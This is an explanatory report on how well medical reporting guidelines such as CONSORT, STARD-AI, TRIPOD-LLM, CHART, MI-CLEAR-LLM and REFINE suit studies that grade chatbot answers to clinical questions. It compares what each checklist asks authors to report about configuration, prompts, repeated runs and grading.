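# Whether clinical trial and diagnostic reporting standards fit evaluations of generative AI models

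## What medical reporting standards do, and what an evaluation of a generative model involves

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what the published report of a study must state, such as who took part, what treatment they got and how the researchers measured the result. Medical journals began to adopt these checklists in the 1990s, and many now ask for a completed one with every manuscript. The same journals publish studies of generative AI models, which are programs that write free text in reply to a request. In a typical study, researchers put a set of clinical questions to a chatbot and report what share of its answers was acceptable. Checklists written for drug trials and blood tests may not suit such a study, because the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time, its answer depends on how the researchers word the question, and someone has to judge whether the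 answer is acceptable.

### Why medicine adopted reporting guidelines

Medicine adopted reporting checklists because too many papers left out information that readers needed. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) cites a study led by Paul Glasziou of 80 trials and reviews that a journal for practising doctors had summarised over one year. Glasziou's team checked how well the original articles described the treatment and found the description inadequate in 41 of them, so a doctor who trusted the results could still have been unsure what to give the patient.

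Missing detail can also hide bias. At a 1993 meeting that led to CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, participants had new data on allocation concealment, which means keeping the person who enrols patients from finding out which treatment the next patient will get. Someone who can find out can steer sicker patients away from one group, which biases the comparison before treatment begins. Readers cannot check for this unless authors report how they hid the allocation sequence, so this became a checklist item. The 2010 revision added an item on changes to a trial's outcomes, after studies had shown that authors often left planned outcomes out of their papers.

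These standards cover only the write-up. The EQUATOR Network, an international initiative that keeps a public library of reporting guidelines, warns in *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* that they are "neither design nor quality appraisal tools". A team can run a bad trial and still satisfy every item by describing it fully. Readers need a separate risk-of-bias tool to judge whether the design makes the result trustworthy.

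The evidence that checklists improve reporting is decent but not conclusive. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. Hopewell and colleagues add that nobody can prove the endorsement caused the difference, and the journals that endorsed CONSORT may already have been stricter. For STARD, the guideline for diagnostic tests, the gain looks small. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of 1.4 more items per paper after the first version came out in 2003.

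### Making a guideline

Moher and colleagues recommend 18 steps for developing a reporting guideline, most of them organisational. The main steps are a literature review, a survey and a meeting. The organisers search for earlier guidelines, evidence of what papers in the field leave out, and known sources of bias, then draft candidate items from what they find. They then run a Delphi survey, in which a large group of experts rates the items by questionnaire, sees the group's ratings and rates again. A smaller group, ideally no more than about 30 people, meets for one to three days to settle the list. A few of them write the final wording and a long companion paper that explains each item with examples. Moher and colleagues' cost estimates add up to about 120,000 Canadian dollars.

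*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates for one such project, a guideline for studies of models that calculate a patient's risk. The organisers entered it in the EQUATOR Network's public register in May 2019. According to the network's *Reporting guidelines under development*, the register lets a second group with the same idea find and join the first, and listing is not an endorsement. The organisers started with 65 candidate items. In spring 2021, 170 people rated them, and an item went through unchanged if at least 70% of raters thought it desirable or essential. That winter, 200 people rated 59 items. An item on involving patients and the public reached only 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it is in the final checklist. ChatGPT came out after the consensus meeting in July 2022 and before the guideline was published in April 2024,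 almost five years after registration.

Not every guideline is developed this way. *Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines*, a systematic review of 60 guidelines published since January 2010, found that only 58% of the developers had reviewed the literature and that more than 30% of the guidelines did not report a consensus process. Even well-made guidelines rarely have direct evidence of the kind that existed for allocation concealment. Moher and colleagues acknowledge that most items rest on agreement among the experts that the information matters.

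### Trials, tests and predictions

CONSORT is for randomised trials, which test whether an intervention helped. Researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison and see which group does better. STARD is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which measure how well a test separates people who have a disease from people who do not. TRIPOD is for prediction models, which turn facts about a patient into a probability. The Framingham score, for instance, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease. Evaluating such a model means checking whether, for example, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill, and whether the people who fall ill had higher predicted risks than the people who stay well.

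CONSORT, STARD and TRIPOD all have versions for AI. CONSORT-AI covers trials. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD to the kind of model behind a chatbot.

### A diagnostic accuracy study

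Asking a chatbot questions and counting the good answers is, in outline, most like a diagnostic accuracy study. In a small example of that design, *Pain over speed bumps in diagnosis of acute appendicitis*, Ashdown, D'Souza and colleagues studied patients whom doctors had referred to the surgeons of a British hospital with possible appendicitis. Of 101 patients, 64 had travelled over speed bumps on the way. The researchers asked whether the bumps had made the pain worse.

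That question is the index test, the test whose accuracy the study measures. The reference standard, the best available way to establish the right answer, was histology, the laboratory examination of tissue from the appendix. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the results as an example of a clear two-by-two table.

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | Total |
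|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pain over bumps | 33 | 21 | 54 |
| No worse pain | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 30 | 64 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, is 33/34 here, or 97%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, is 9/30, or 30%. Both figures come from few patients, so Ashdown and colleagues give each a 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that it would cover the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval runs from 85% to 100% for sensitivity and from 15% to 49% for specificity.

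Both figures are needed because overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of error a test makes. The speed-bump question gave the right result for 33 + 9 = 42 of the 64 patients, or 66%. It missed only one person with appendicitis but raised a false alarm in 21 of the 30 people without it. A doctor might use such a test to help rule appendicitis out, but should not decide to operate because of a positive result alone.

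The figures also depend on which patients were tested. *Can The 'Speed Bump Sign' Be a Diagnostic Tool for Acute Appendicitis* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2022) reviews four studies of the same sign, with 343 participants in total. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 97% and specificity from 30% to 52%. Such variation is normal. Cohen and colleagues describe exercise tests for coronary disease that detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel and 77% of patients with three, so the test will be more sensitive at a hospital that sees sicker people.

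### An evaluation of a generative model

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot gives sound answers to clinical questions. They put together 50 questions. In one, a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The researchers place each question in a prompt, which is the full text sent to the model and may also include instructions about length or tone. They also choose a configuration, meaning the model version, its settings and any tools it may use, as far as the company that runs the model allows. The model then writes an answer, perhaps three paragraphs long.

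A grader, who may be a doctor or another language model, marks each answer acceptable or not using a rubric, a set of written criteria. For the warfarin question, the rubric might require a warning about bleeding and the name of a safer painkiller. The grader finds 35 of the 50 answers acceptable, and the researchers report a score of 70%.

If researchers gave a generative model the same 50 prompts on two consecutive days, they would probably get different answers. Gallifant and colleagues explain that developers train these models to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software usually draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

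If the text so far is "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is", a model might give "risky" a probability of 60%, "dangerous" 30% and "fine" 10%. One run in ten will then continue with "fine", and the rest of that answer will tend to be consistent with it, because the model predicts each later word from the text that precedes it. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of word is. With temperature *T*, the software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so "fine" appears in about one run in fifty. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely word, though tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which word that is when two are almost equally likely.

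Researchers call these differences between repeated answers to one prompt "sampling variability". The 70% describes only one set of 50 answers, so in a second run with the same setup, the grader might accept 33 or 38.

Grading a model's answers adds further uncertainty. Gallifant and colleagues point out that medical questions often have no single correct answer and that people judge free text subjectively. Most automatic scores measure how closely the wording resembles a reference text, so an answer can score well while leaving out a warning about bleeding. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because researchers can check the answers against a key, but patients do not usually ask questions in that form.

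### The two studies side by side

| | Speed-bump study | Chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 64 patients with possible appendicitis | 50 clinical questions |
| Index test | A question about the journey | A model with its configuration and prompt |
| Raw result | Worse pain, or not | Several paragraphs of text |
| Source of the right answer | Histology | A grader with a rubric |
| Summary | Sensitivity 97%, specificity 30% | 35 of 50 acceptable, 70% |

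The diagnostic design rests on several assumptions that may not hold for the chatbot. One is that the test is fixed. Accuracy may change from hospital to hospital, but the procedure should stay the same, and authors who follow STARD describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. In an example of good practice from Cohen and colleagues, a report on a blood test states that the samples were stored at −80°C and that each had been through one freeze-thaw cycle. Medical tests are not always fixed either, since two radiologists can read the same scan differently. But a chatbot can give a good answer and a bad one to the same question within a minute, and the company can replace the model under the same name.

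Diagnostic studies also sort results into categories. Where the raw result is a number, such as a concentration in the blood, researchers set a cut-off, and Cohen and colleagues warn that choosing it after seeing the data tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. For certain tests, researchers have reported that as many as 40% of results are indeterminate, meaning neither positive nor negative, and STARD has an item on how the study handled them. A generative model's answer, such as three paragraphs of advice on ibuprofen, has no natural cut-off. It may be right about the bleeding, vague about the alternative and wrong about a dose, and whoever wrote the rubric decided how to grade the whole answer.

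The reference standard is also harder to keep independent of the index test when evaluating a chatbot. A pathologist can examine an appendix without knowing what the patient felt on the way to hospital. Cohen and colleagues note that knowing the index test result can sway the people who apply the reference standard and make the test look too accurate, especially when the judgement is subjective. The chatbot's grader has to know the result, because it is the text being graded. Doctors can write a reference answer in advance, but someone must still decide whether the chatbot's answer matches it.

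The last assumption is that the sample consists of patients. STARD has items on where the researchers found the patients and whether they took everyone who qualified, a random selection, or whoever was convenient. From these, a reader can tell what kind of people the 97% applies to. The 50 questions might come from an examination, from real patients' messages, or from the researchers themselves, and what the 70% implies about the next patient's question depends on the source. The questions also don't divide into sick and healthy, so the score can't be broken down into sensitivity and specificity. It is more comparable to the speed-bump question's overall accuracy of 66%.

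## Choosing a checklist for the study at hand

The chatbot study looks like a diagnostic accuracy study but breaks several of that design's assumptions, so completing STARD-AI alone isn't enough. Since 2024, researchers have published at least six checklists for medical studies of generative models, with overlapping scopes. Which one fits depends mostly on whether patients or clinicians used the model during the study and what the researchers compared its answers with.

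### When people use the model

The report of a randomised trial, in which some people work with the model and others work without it, should follow CONSORT and its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI (SPIRIT-AI is the counterpart for trial protocols). If a hospital tries out a system with a few clinicians before any trial, the report should follow DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical evaluation of AI systems that support decisions. DECIDE-AI fits less well for a chatbot that patients consult alone at home.

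Both CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI came out before ChatGPT. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), which introduced one of the newer checklists, points out that guidelines such as CONSORT-AI include little on prompts or on answers that vary between runs. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review from October 2026, found that only 20 of 74 trial reports gave the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Some authors may have been unable to report it, since half of the reports concerned off-the-shelf commercial products, whose makers often keep the system prompt secret.

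A trial report therefore needs a second checklist that covers the model. REFINE's developers suggest CONSORT-AI for the trial design and REFINE for the model. Another candidate is CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, but in practice it is not enough for a trial by itself. Its developers say that it does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time. Until they publish the extensions they plan for other designs, they encourage authors to fill in CHART alongside CONSORT or STROBE, the guideline for observational studies.

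### Diagnosis and prediction

STARD-AI is the right choice when the model's answer amounts to a category that researchers can check against a reference standard. Suppose they give a model the notes of the 64 patients from the speed-bump study, ask whether each patient has appendicitis, and compare the answers with histology. They can then fill in a two-by-two table and compute sensitivity and specificity as they would for any other test.

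Sounderajah and colleagues started from the 2015 version of STARD and added or changed 18 items. They reviewed the literature, surveyed experts and consulted patients and the public, then ran a Delphi survey with more than 240 participants and held a consensus meeting. The new material covers the data set, how the developers built and tested the AI system, and whether the system is fair to different groups of patients.

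The protocol for this work, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, dates from 2021. Many of the 40 numbered items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* suit a program that reads scans better than one that writes text. For example, authors have to name the manufacturer and model of the devices that captured the data, and describe how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, but no item mentions a prompt. The checklist is also long, and one preprint's checklist, for a test based on sound recordings, has nine blank entries, including the one for the intended sample size.

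TRIPOD+AI is the reporting guideline for a model that calculates a patient's risk. If a large language model makes the prediction, for example by predicting which intensive care patients will die, the authors should use TRIPOD-LLM, which has a category for forecasting outcomes.

### Putting questions to a model

Many evaluations are simpler than any of these. Researchers put questions to an existing model and grade its answers. Two guidelines, CHART and TRIPOD-LLM, cover such studies.

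CHART is for studies that ask a chatbot about clinical evidence or health advice, on anything from prevention to treatment, and evaluate its answers. According to *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), CHART applies whether researchers reach the model through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts to the model directly.

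The development of CHART was thorough. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) reports that the group screened 7,752 papers and found 137 relevant studies, all from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% of those studies reported basic facts about the questioning, such as the date or the number of chat sessions or prompts. The group drew 120 candidate items from this review and invited 1,043 people to rate them, of whom 531 completed both rounds of the Delphi survey. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then settled the list in three four-hour meetings. Finally, researchers who had published earlier chatbot studies tried out the draft on published papers. The finished checklist has 12 items, divided into 39 subitems, and the EQUATOR Network lists six journals that published it simultaneously.

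TRIPOD-LLM covers far more, from building a new language model to testing one in a hospital. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the research design and task, so most authors can skip some. Authors first state which of four designs they used: building a model, developing a method, evaluating an existing model, or evaluating a model in a healthcare setting. They then pick one or more of nine tasks, such as summarising records, translating, or answering questions at length. A study that grades free-text answers from an existing model would come under "LLM evaluation" and "long-form question-answering". If the questions were multiple choice, the task would be "classification", because the model only has to pick a label.

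Gallifant and colleagues registered TRIPOD-LLM in May 2024 and published it in January 2025, whereas TRIPOD+AI took almost five years. To save time, they ran an expedited Delphi survey, which they acknowledge may have limited the range of opinion behind the checklist. They wrote it with text-only models in mind. They still recommend it for studies that include images, but ask authors to use common sense in applying it.

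CHART and TRIPOD-LLM overlap on chatbots. Gallifant and colleagues include chatbots in their list of tasks for TRIPOD-LLM, and their example of long-form question answering is a study of replies to patients' messages, which is health advice. Huo and colleagues try to separate the two guidelines by assigning evidence summaries and health advice to CHART, and tasks such as classifying notes, retrieving papers, generating documents and predicting outcomes to TRIPOD-LLM. All four of them helped to write CHART, but two, Gary Collins and Giovanni Cacciamani, also helped to write TRIPOD-LLM, so they are probably not just promoting their own guideline. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends TRIPOD-LLM for the whole field.

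The choice of checklist affects what readers will learn. CHART requires every study to provide a protocol, while TRIPOD-LLM has items on the protocol and registration only for evaluations in healthcare settings. CHART also requires a report on any harmful or misleading answers, and all of the chatbot's answers in full, so that a sceptical doctor can grade them again. TRIPOD-LLM has items on the date the model's training ended, settings such as temperature, and how far the graders agreed. CHART's checklist names none of these for an off-the-shelf model.

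CHART is the better starting point for studies of models that give health advice, because an author can easily add a temperature setting, but readers cannot reconstruct the model's answers if the paper leaves them out. TRIPOD-LLM is the better choice for other uses of language models, such as summarising discharge letters or extracting diagnoses from notes.

### Checklists for how researchers ran the model

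MI-CLEAR-LLM leaves most of the study design aside and concentrates on how researchers chose, set up and questioned the model. The first version, from 2024, dealt mainly with chatbots on company websites. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, extended it to models that researchers reach through an API or run on their own computers. It has eight categories:

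- the identity of the model
- the access route
- the type of input
- any adaptation of the model to the task
- how the researchers developed the prompts
- how they submitted them
- how they dealt with randomness
- whether the test questions overlap with data used to train or adapt the model

Park and colleagues intend their checklist to supplement broader guidelines, which they think say too little about the points it covers. Six of the seven authors work in radiology departments, and their article does not describe a Delphi survey.

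REFINE, from February 2026, covers much of the same material in more detail and adds a lot of new material. Its 44 items are divided into six sections covering the model, the prompts, control of randomness, the data, evaluation of the answers, and the model's use in practice. It applies to models that handle images as well as text. Authors answer "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable" for each item, and REFINE's website explains the items and totals the answers.

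Its developers put 39 draft items to 54 experts from 16 countries. An item stayed if at least 75% of the experts wanted to keep it, with or without changes. All 39 items passed the first round, and every item the experts proposed for the second round passed too. This shows wide agreement, but because every item passed, the survey can't show which ones are essential. About two thirds of the development group specialised in AI for radiology, and nobody outside the group tested the checklist before publication.

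Other checklists have a smaller role here. The EQUATOR Network's *Development, Evaluation, and Assessment of Large Language Models (DEAL) Checklist* entry describes two versions of DEAL, one for studies that build or substantially retrain a model and a simpler one for studies that use an existing model with little adjustment. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 2020 checklist for predictive AI into MI-CLAIM-GEN, which mixes reporting items with advice on method, such as developing prompts on cases excluded from the final test. Some checklists cover a single task or specialty. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) is for studies of medical text summarisation, and McKinney and colleagues mention FLAIR for radiology.

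GAMER and CANGARU are for disclosing that a researcher used generative AI to help with the research or the writing, and do not cover the evaluation of a model.

### What each checklist requires

To interpret a score such as 70%, a reader needs at least five pieces of information. The table compares the five main checklists on each of them, going by the wording of the items:

- *Configuration*: the version of the model, the access route and the sampling settings
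- *Prompt*: the text that the researchers sent
- *Question numbers*: how many questions they used, and why that many
- *Repeated answers*: how often they ran each prompt, and how much the answers differed
- *Grader*: who judged the answers, and by what criteria

"Partly" means an item names only some of the information or requires it only in certain studies. "Absent" means no item names the information, though a careful author might still include it under a general heading such as "sufficient detail to allow replication". The numbers identify the relevant items, except for MI-CLEAR-LLM, which does not number its items.

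| | Configuration | Prompt | Question numbers | Repeated answers | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Partly (13) | Absent | Asked for (22) | Absent | Partly (12, 15c) |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Asked for (6a, 6c, 7c) | Partly (6c, 9a, 9b) | Partly (5b, 16a) | Partly (6c, 7a) | Asked for (7d) |
| CHART | Partly (3a, 6a) | Asked for (5b) | Asked for (8) | Partly (9a) | Asked for (7a, 7b) |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Asked for | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Absent |
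| REFINE | Asked for (1.1, 1.6, 3.1) | Asked for (2.3) | Partly (4.6) | Asked for (5.6) | Asked for (5.1, 5.2) |

Some of these marks are close calls. TRIPOD-LLM gets only "partly" for the prompt because its items cover how researchers designed and selected their prompts, and what data they used to do it, but do not explicitly require the text. An author could describe that process in detail without printing the prompt. For repeated answers, TRIPOD-LLM lists "consistency" as one of several things to report, and CHART covers "any evaluation of reproducibility", which an author who ran each prompt once can skip. CHART's flow diagram is stricter than its checklist because it has boxes for the number of repeat queries and the number of discrepancies.

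STARD-AI has an item on analyses of variability in accuracy, which in a diagnostic study usually means differences between hospitals, readers or groups of patients. The item does not mention repeating the same test on the same input. The checklist's items on graders cover who labelled the data set and how the result categories are defined. A study of free text needs to report more, because someone has to assign each answer to a category.

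The last column is mostly about human graders. The guidelines require less when a language model does the grading. REFINE names this as one possible method of evaluation, CHART's diagram has a box for automated evaluators, and TRIPOD-LLM has an item on models that label data. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents that search the medical literature before answering a clinical question, and used language models to grade the results. It reported against TRIPOD-LLM and a second guideline, but found no dedicated item in either for the model graders or for the software that connects an agent to its search tools. It described the graders and the software in the body of the paper instead.

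No checklist in the table has "asked for" in all five columns. REFINE comes closest, lacking only a requirement to explain the number of questions. CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM together cover all five columns, as do STARD-AI and REFINE. TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM together cover four, since neither has an item on how the researchers chose the number of questions.

### Which version to use

CHART and TRIPOD-LLM are living documents, meaning their developers intend to revise them as the field changes rather than waiting years for a new edition. An expert panel for TRIPOD-LLM is supposed to meet every three months to consider changes. It can modify, merge, split or retire items, and the current version is on the TRIPOD-LLM website. Gallifant and colleagues warn that the checklist in their paper will probably become outdated, and ask authors to cite the version they used.

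The CHART Collaborative planned to review new developments every six months until the end of 2026. Changing an item requires at least 90% of a standing panel of 14 to agree, so if everyone votes, two members can block a change. The group set the threshold this high because frequent reviews create many chances to make unnecessary changes.

By early December 2026, neither checklist appears to have changed. *EvidenceAgentBench*, from November, lists the same TRIPOD-LLM items for abstracts as the January 2025 paper. CHART's extensions for trials and other designs do not seem to have come out yet. Its developers are due to reconsider their timetable by the end of the year, so authors submitting in 2027 should check for updates before they fill in the form. REFINE's developers plan a formal review every two years, so the first should fall in early 2028.

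Slow revision matters more for some items than for others. The requirement to print the prompt will probably stay useful for years. *EvidenceAgentBench* shows that the lack of an item for agent software is already a problem, and more researchers will notice it as they test agents instead of chatbots.

### Whether medicine needs so many checklists

Reviews differ on how many AI checklists there are. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of methodological rigor and limited coverage of generative artificial intelligence*, counted 68 in medicine up to the end of 2024. *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, a review from April 2024, included 26, 12 of which were each specific to one field, such as dermatology or dental research. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, found 27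 from 2020 to 2025, but considered only open-access articles in English. Luo and colleagues searched more widely, including a Chinese database and Google Scholar, so their count is probably the best estimate. Only five of their 68 guidelines (7.4%) addressed generative AI.

The argument for specialised checklists is that authors can complete a general one and still leave out what matters. An author can complete every item of STARD-AI without giving the prompt, and most trial reports did not include the system prompt. A checklist is meant to remind authors of things they would otherwise forget, so its items have to be specific. A general item such as "describe the index test in sufficient detail" helps only authors who already know that changing one word in a prompt can change the answer. A specialised checklist also leaves out irrelevant questions about scanners and disease severity.

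Authors bear part of the burden of long or overlapping checklists. A trial of a chatbot already calls for CONSORT and CONSORT-AI. REFINE would add 44 items, several of which cover matters that trial authors have to report anyway, such as ethics approval, data sharing and statistical methods. Vinay and colleagues list STARD-AI's length among its limitations because it could discourage use.

Having several checklists to choose from also causes problems for readers. The evidence that CONSORT improves reporting comes from journals that endorsed one well-known standard for one kind of study. If one journal adopts CHART, another TRIPOD-LLM and a third REFINE, some papers will report the model's temperature setting and others its full answers, which will make their results harder to pool. Authors who can choose any checklist can also pick one that leaves out their study's weak point. A team that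 graded answers carelessly could satisfy every item in MI-CLEAR-LLM, because it has no items on graders.

Many of the guidelines also give little evidence that they were developed rigorously. Luo and colleagues found that 39.7% described how they were developed, and about a third followed the EQUATOR Network's recommendations. Vinay and colleagues scored each guideline with AGREE II, a standard instrument for appraising guidelines. For rigour of development, STARD-AI scored 99%, TRIPOD-LLM 98%, CHART 89%, and the 2024 version of MI-CLEAR-LLM 39%.

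These scores deserve some caution because AGREE II is an instrument for clinical practice guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat patients. Vinay and colleagues fault TRIPOD+AI, for example, for not clearly presenting the options for managing the patient's condition, which no reporting guideline would do. A careful process also does not guarantee useful items. MI-CLEAR-LLM has the lowest score of the four, yet its current version has the clearest requirements on repeated answers.

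The guidelines overlap even though the groups behind them knew of one another. Collins is an author of STARD-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, and Gallifant and colleagues describe CHART as complementary to their own guideline, TRIPOD-LLM. Both projects were in the EQUATOR Network's register, and both went ahead. Researchers in other fields are developing more checklists. Huo and colleagues mention projects for health economics and qualitative research, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a form called GUIDE-LLM, for studies that use language models in behavioural and social science.

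The specialised items are useful, but most of them don't need their own checklist. Perhaps a dozen items would cover what distinguishes a generative model from other objects of medical research: the configuration, the prompt, the repeated runs, the grading, and the chance that the test questions were in the training data. A short module with those items could accompany CONSORT, STARD or any other guideline for a study design. MI-CLEAR-LLM is already close to such a module and mainly lacks a section on grading. Until one exists, authors can do roughly the same by filling in one checklist for the design and one for the model, and ignoring the others unless a journal requires them.

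### The choice for the 50 questions

In the running example, researchers put 50 clinical questions to an existing chatbot. The chatbot gives health advice, such as whether a woman on warfarin can take ibuprofen, so the researchers should use CHART and add MI-CLEAR-LLM for the settings and repeated runs. CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI do not apply because nobody assigned patients to groups or acted on the answers. STARD-AI is ruled out because the questions have no yes-or-no answer that histology could confirm. The chatbot does not estimate anyone's risk, so checklists for risk prediction models do not apply either.

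CHART requires the researchers to print all 50 prompts and answers, give the date and city in which they ran the prompts, and say whether each question had its own chat session. They must also describe the graders, define what counted as acceptable, and explain what was wrong with the 15 answers that failed and whether any could have harmed a patient. A reader who sees only "70%" can't tell whether those 15 answers were a little vague or recommended ibuprofen without a warning.

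MI-CLEAR-LLM also requires researchers to report the model's temperature, if they could see or set it, and how many times they asked each question. They have to state where the questions came from and whether the model might have been trained on them, which is possible if the questions came from a public website.

A different design would change the choice of checklist. If the 50 questions were multiple-choice items from a medical examination, the study would test knowledge more than advice, and TRIPOD-LLM's classification category would fit better. If the researchers gave the chatbot to half of a clinic's patients and compared their health with that of the other half, they would need CONSORT-AI first and CHART or REFINE second.

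CHART requires authors to report how they determined their sample size, which may embarrass them whatever their score. If they chose 50 because it is a round number, they should report that.

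## Recording which model was tested and how it was run

CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM both require the researchers to identify the chatbot that gave the 35 acceptable answers. Product names such as ChatGPT and Copilot make this difficult, because each can refer to many models and many ways of running them.

### Why a product name is not enough

Companies often release several dated versions of a model, known as snapshots, under one name. Park and colleagues give the example of a website that offers "gpt-4o", which could be running the snapshot from May, August or November 2024 and may switch between them without notice. Some chatbots don't even show the model's name. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* tested the free versions of five chatbots and named the model behind four of them, but Microsoft's Copilot did not show which model it was using.

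The model is also only part of the product. The company may add a hidden system prompt to every conversation, or let the chatbot draw on a memory of the user's earlier chats. A researcher who has spent a month asking about blood thinners could therefore get a different answer about ibuprofen than a new user would. Earlier questions in the same chat also affect the answer, so questions asked in one chat are not independent tests.

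An API avoids most of this, because each request starts afresh unless the researchers include earlier exchanges. Park and colleagues recommend using one for standalone medical questions. But patients use the website, and some researchers want to test what patients see. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, compared chatbots as their websites presented them, not the underlying models alone. Both approaches are reasonable, but one tests the model and the other tests the product built on it, so researchers have to report which they used.

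Reasoning modes and tools can also change the score. In a reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and users can often turn the mode on or off or choose how much reasoning the model does. With a tool such as web search, the model can look up whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin instead of relying on its training.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how such differences might combine. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix software bugs, and applies nine downgrades, such as removing tools or using a weaker model. If the downgrades act independently, their effects multiply, so nine losses of 10% each would leave 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the original score. The paper's own estimates leave about 12%, which gives a score of 9.9%. These estimates don't measure what each setting contributes,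 because only three of the nine come from direct comparisons on the test, and all three also involve a change of model. The estimate for reasoning, for example, compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4.

Even guidance on reporting can get these details wrong. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) explains CHART item by item and includes an invented report as an illustration. In that report, the researchers say they used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at a temperature of 0.8 through the ChatGPT website, where users normally can't choose either. The CHART Collaborative warns that the example does not show good methods, but an author who copied it could still report a snapshot and settings that were not the ones used to produce the answers.

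### What the checklists require

The table breaks the configuration down into its parts and uses the same labels as the earlier comparison of checklists.

| | STARD-AI | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | MI-CLEAR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly (13) | Asked for (6a) | Asked for (3a) | Asked for |
| Date of the test | Absent | Asked for if closed-source (7c) | Asked for (6b) | Asked for if proprietary |
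| Access route | Absent | Partly (7c) | Asked for (6a) | Asked for |
| Separate chats | Absent | Absent | Asked for (6c) | Asked for |
| Hidden prompts and memory | Absent | Absent | Absent | Asked for when known |
| Sampling settings | Absent | Asked for (6c) | Partly (4c) | Asked for |
| Tools such as web search | Absent | Absent | Partly (4a, 4c) | Partly |
| Reasoning mode | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

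STARD-AI relies mostly on item 15a, its general requirement that authors describe the index test in enough detail for replication. Under item 13 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors report the version number of the software "used to engineer the index test", a phrase they could take to mean a programming library instead of the model.

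TRIPOD-LLM is more specific, but its item 6c, on model settings such as temperature, applies to tests of an existing model and not to evaluations in healthcare settings. A hospital that tries out a closed-source model on its wards therefore has to report the date but not the temperature. This is probably an oversight, since model settings matter at least as much when the answers affect patients.

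CHART distinguishes the model from the chatbot built on it, and item 3a requires the name, version, and date of release or last update for both. Item 4c covers a model's parameters only if someone has adapted the model, so it does not clearly require researchers to report the temperature setting of an ordinary chatbot.

MI-CLEAR-LLM requires the most detail of the four, including the code that identifies the exact software release when researchers run a model on their own computers.

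CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM cover a model's use of tools only indirectly. CHART's glossary counts a model that retrieves outside information as a "tuned" model, and Park and colleagues treat web search as a way of adapting a model to a task. An author who left web search on because it was the default might not realize that either item applies.

### How often papers include these details

Gringras and Salahshoor checked papers for this information in an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" in papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers, about a third of them in medicine. Gringras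 and Salahshoor could obtain machine-readable full texts for 4,766 of these.

| Information | Papers that gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the evaluation, in the full text | 877 of 4,757 | 18.4% |
| Reasoning mode, in the full text | 111 of 524 | 21.2% |
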